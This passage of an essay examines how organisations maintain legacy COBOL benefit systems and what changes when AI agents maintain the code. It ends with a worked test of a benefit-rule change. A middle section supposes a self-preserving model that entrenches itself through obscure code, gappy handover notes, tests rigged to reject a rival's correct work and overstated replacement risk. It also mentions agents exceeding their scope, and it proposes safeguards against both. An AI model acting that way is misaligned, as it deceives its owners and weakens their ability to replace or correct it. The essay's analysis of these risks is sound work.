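The history is most informative about how organisations respond to risks they know about. The US Defense Department was still running its contract payment system more than 20 years after its planned retirement date. New Jersey's lawmakers heard warnings about the state's benefit system before 2020. Managers with short terms had little reason to pay for benefits that would go to their successors, and AI doesn't change that. It may make waiting more attractive, since using an agent to keep an old system running for another year is cheaper than replacing it. IBM argues similarly that AI "strengthens the mainframe case" by preserving knowledge and making up for the experts who retire.

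Organisations also lost knowledge unintentionally, as Mizuho did when it moved staff off its new system. The same could happen with AI agents, though some engineers say the habit predates them. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) records one who called the loss of understanding "not an AI problem" but a bad practice that AI amplifies. People raise this point to defend the tools, but if it is true, it makes the COBOL record more useful, because that record shows the results of thirty years of the practice.

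Cheap rewriting doesn't remove the need to know what a system should do. Fowler mentions a promising technique in which a model interviews a human expert to check whether a specification is correct, but this requires an expert to be available. Experienced COBOL developers surveyed for *COBOL-Coder* (2026) regarded AI models as productivity aids rather than independent developers. Models have improved since the survey, and these developers have jobs to protect, but they would also have to notice if the system made a wrong payment.

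### Maintainers with goals of their own

IBM and the contractors who maintain old COBOL have always had an interest in staying needed. Customers know this and can discount their advice. Some programmers have surely left their work undocumented to protect their jobs. But no programmer works for thousands of organisations at once, as an AI model could, and programmers eventually retire.

A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users didn't intend, would be a different kind of maintainer because it might resist being replaced. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains why this wouldn't require feelings or a wish to live. A system that has been switched off can't finish its task, so staying in use helps with almost any task. For example, an agent told to keep a company's payment system running reliably for the next five years could treat a plan to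 hand the work to a rival model as a threat to that goal.

An agent in this position could protect its role in many ways. It could write code that it follows easily and other models don't, leave gaps in the handover notes, or write tests that reject a competitor's correct work. If managers asked it to assess a replacement, it could overstate the risk. Each of these would look like ordinary poor work, and an engineer reading the code couldn't tell whether the agent had made it hard to follow on purpose.

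It is uncertain how likely agents are to entrench themselves in the codebases they maintain. Agents that maintain code today mostly work on tasks lasting minutes or hours, and an agent fixing one bug gains little from still being in use next year. In 2026, some agents acted outside their authorised scope. These incidents show that developers can't yet rely on agents to respect limits, though such behaviour falls short of entrenchment. The risk would grow if companies gave agents long-term goals and let them keep their own notes.

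A model could also become hard to replace without trying to. Suppose one model wrote most of a company's code, and every year the company tests several models on how quickly they can change that code. The incumbent has an advantage because the code is written in its style, so it wins and writes more of the code. After a few rounds no rival comes close, and the company is as dependent on the model as if the model had planned it, even though no one has done anything wrong.

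The owner can protect itself against both without working out which one it faces. It can give a model from another supplier a real change to make every few months, and record how long that takes. If the time keeps growing, the system is becoming harder to hand over, whatever the reason. A second copy of the maintaining model would be no use, because it would share the first copy's habits and any goals it had. The owner should also keep the specifications and some of the tests where the maintaining agent can't edit them.

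### A test: the law changes and the maintainer is away

The practical question for any of these systems is how long it would take to pay people correctly after a rule change. Suppose a state uses the program from the first section to set a claimant's weekly benefit at their best quarterly wages divided by 26, up to $444. The legislature decides that new claims from 1 January, eight weeks away, will use the average of the two best quarters instead, as Alabama does. The usual maintainer is unavailable.

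The new benefit formula is a single line of arithmetic, but the program that calculates the benefit may receive only the best quarter's wages, because an earlier program dropped the rest. In that case, somebody has to add a field to the record and update every program that shares its layout. Before anybody changes the code, a benefits specialist should work out some cases by hand from the law.

| Claimant | Two best quarters | Old program pays | New law requires | Mistake it would catch |
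|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files in January | $10,000 and $7,000 | $384.61 | $326.92 | The old formula still in use |
| Filed in December, still claiming | $10,000 and $7,000 | $384.61 | $384.61 | New rule applied to old claims |
| Files in January, worked one quarter | $10,000 and $0 | $384.61 | $192.30 | Empty quarter left out of the average |
| Files in January, high earner | $30,000 and $30,000 | $153.84 | $444.00 | Three-digit field still overflowing |

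As in the earlier test with an invented benefit, timing stops when a test copy of the system pays all these cases correctly. The times below are invented to illustrate how the outcome depends on who is available.

| Who makes the change | Weeks to find them | Weeks to learn the system | Weeks to change it | Weeks to check it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COBOL: the usual team | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
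| COBOL: contractors, after the team has left | 3 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 17 |
| Agents' code: another supplier's model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Agents' code: the staff, with no model | 0 | 20 | 4 | 3 | 27 |

If a substitute model is available 19 times out of 20, the agents' system takes a little over five weeks on average, compared with 17 for a COBOL system that has lost its team. But in the remaining case, claimants would wait 19 weeks past the deadline. If other states used the same model, they would all face this delay at once and bid for the same few engineers, much as states needed help at the same time in 2020.

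Clerks can calculate benefits correctly without the program, at perhaps ten minutes a claim. At that rate, 5,000 new claims a week would take 21 full-time clerks, which a state could manage for a few months. New Jersey's peak of nearly 214,000 claims in a week would have taken about 890. An agency that relies on manual calculation as a fallback should therefore know how many claims a week its staff could process.

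An agency could run the test in a few weeks, using a past change to the law whose correct results it already knows. It would run the test once with a different supplier's model and once with its own staff and no model. Every row of the table includes three weeks of checking, because a person who understands the law has to produce the expected amounts and explain any differences. An agency that has let its benefits specialists go can't tell when the results are correct, so it can't measure how long the change took.
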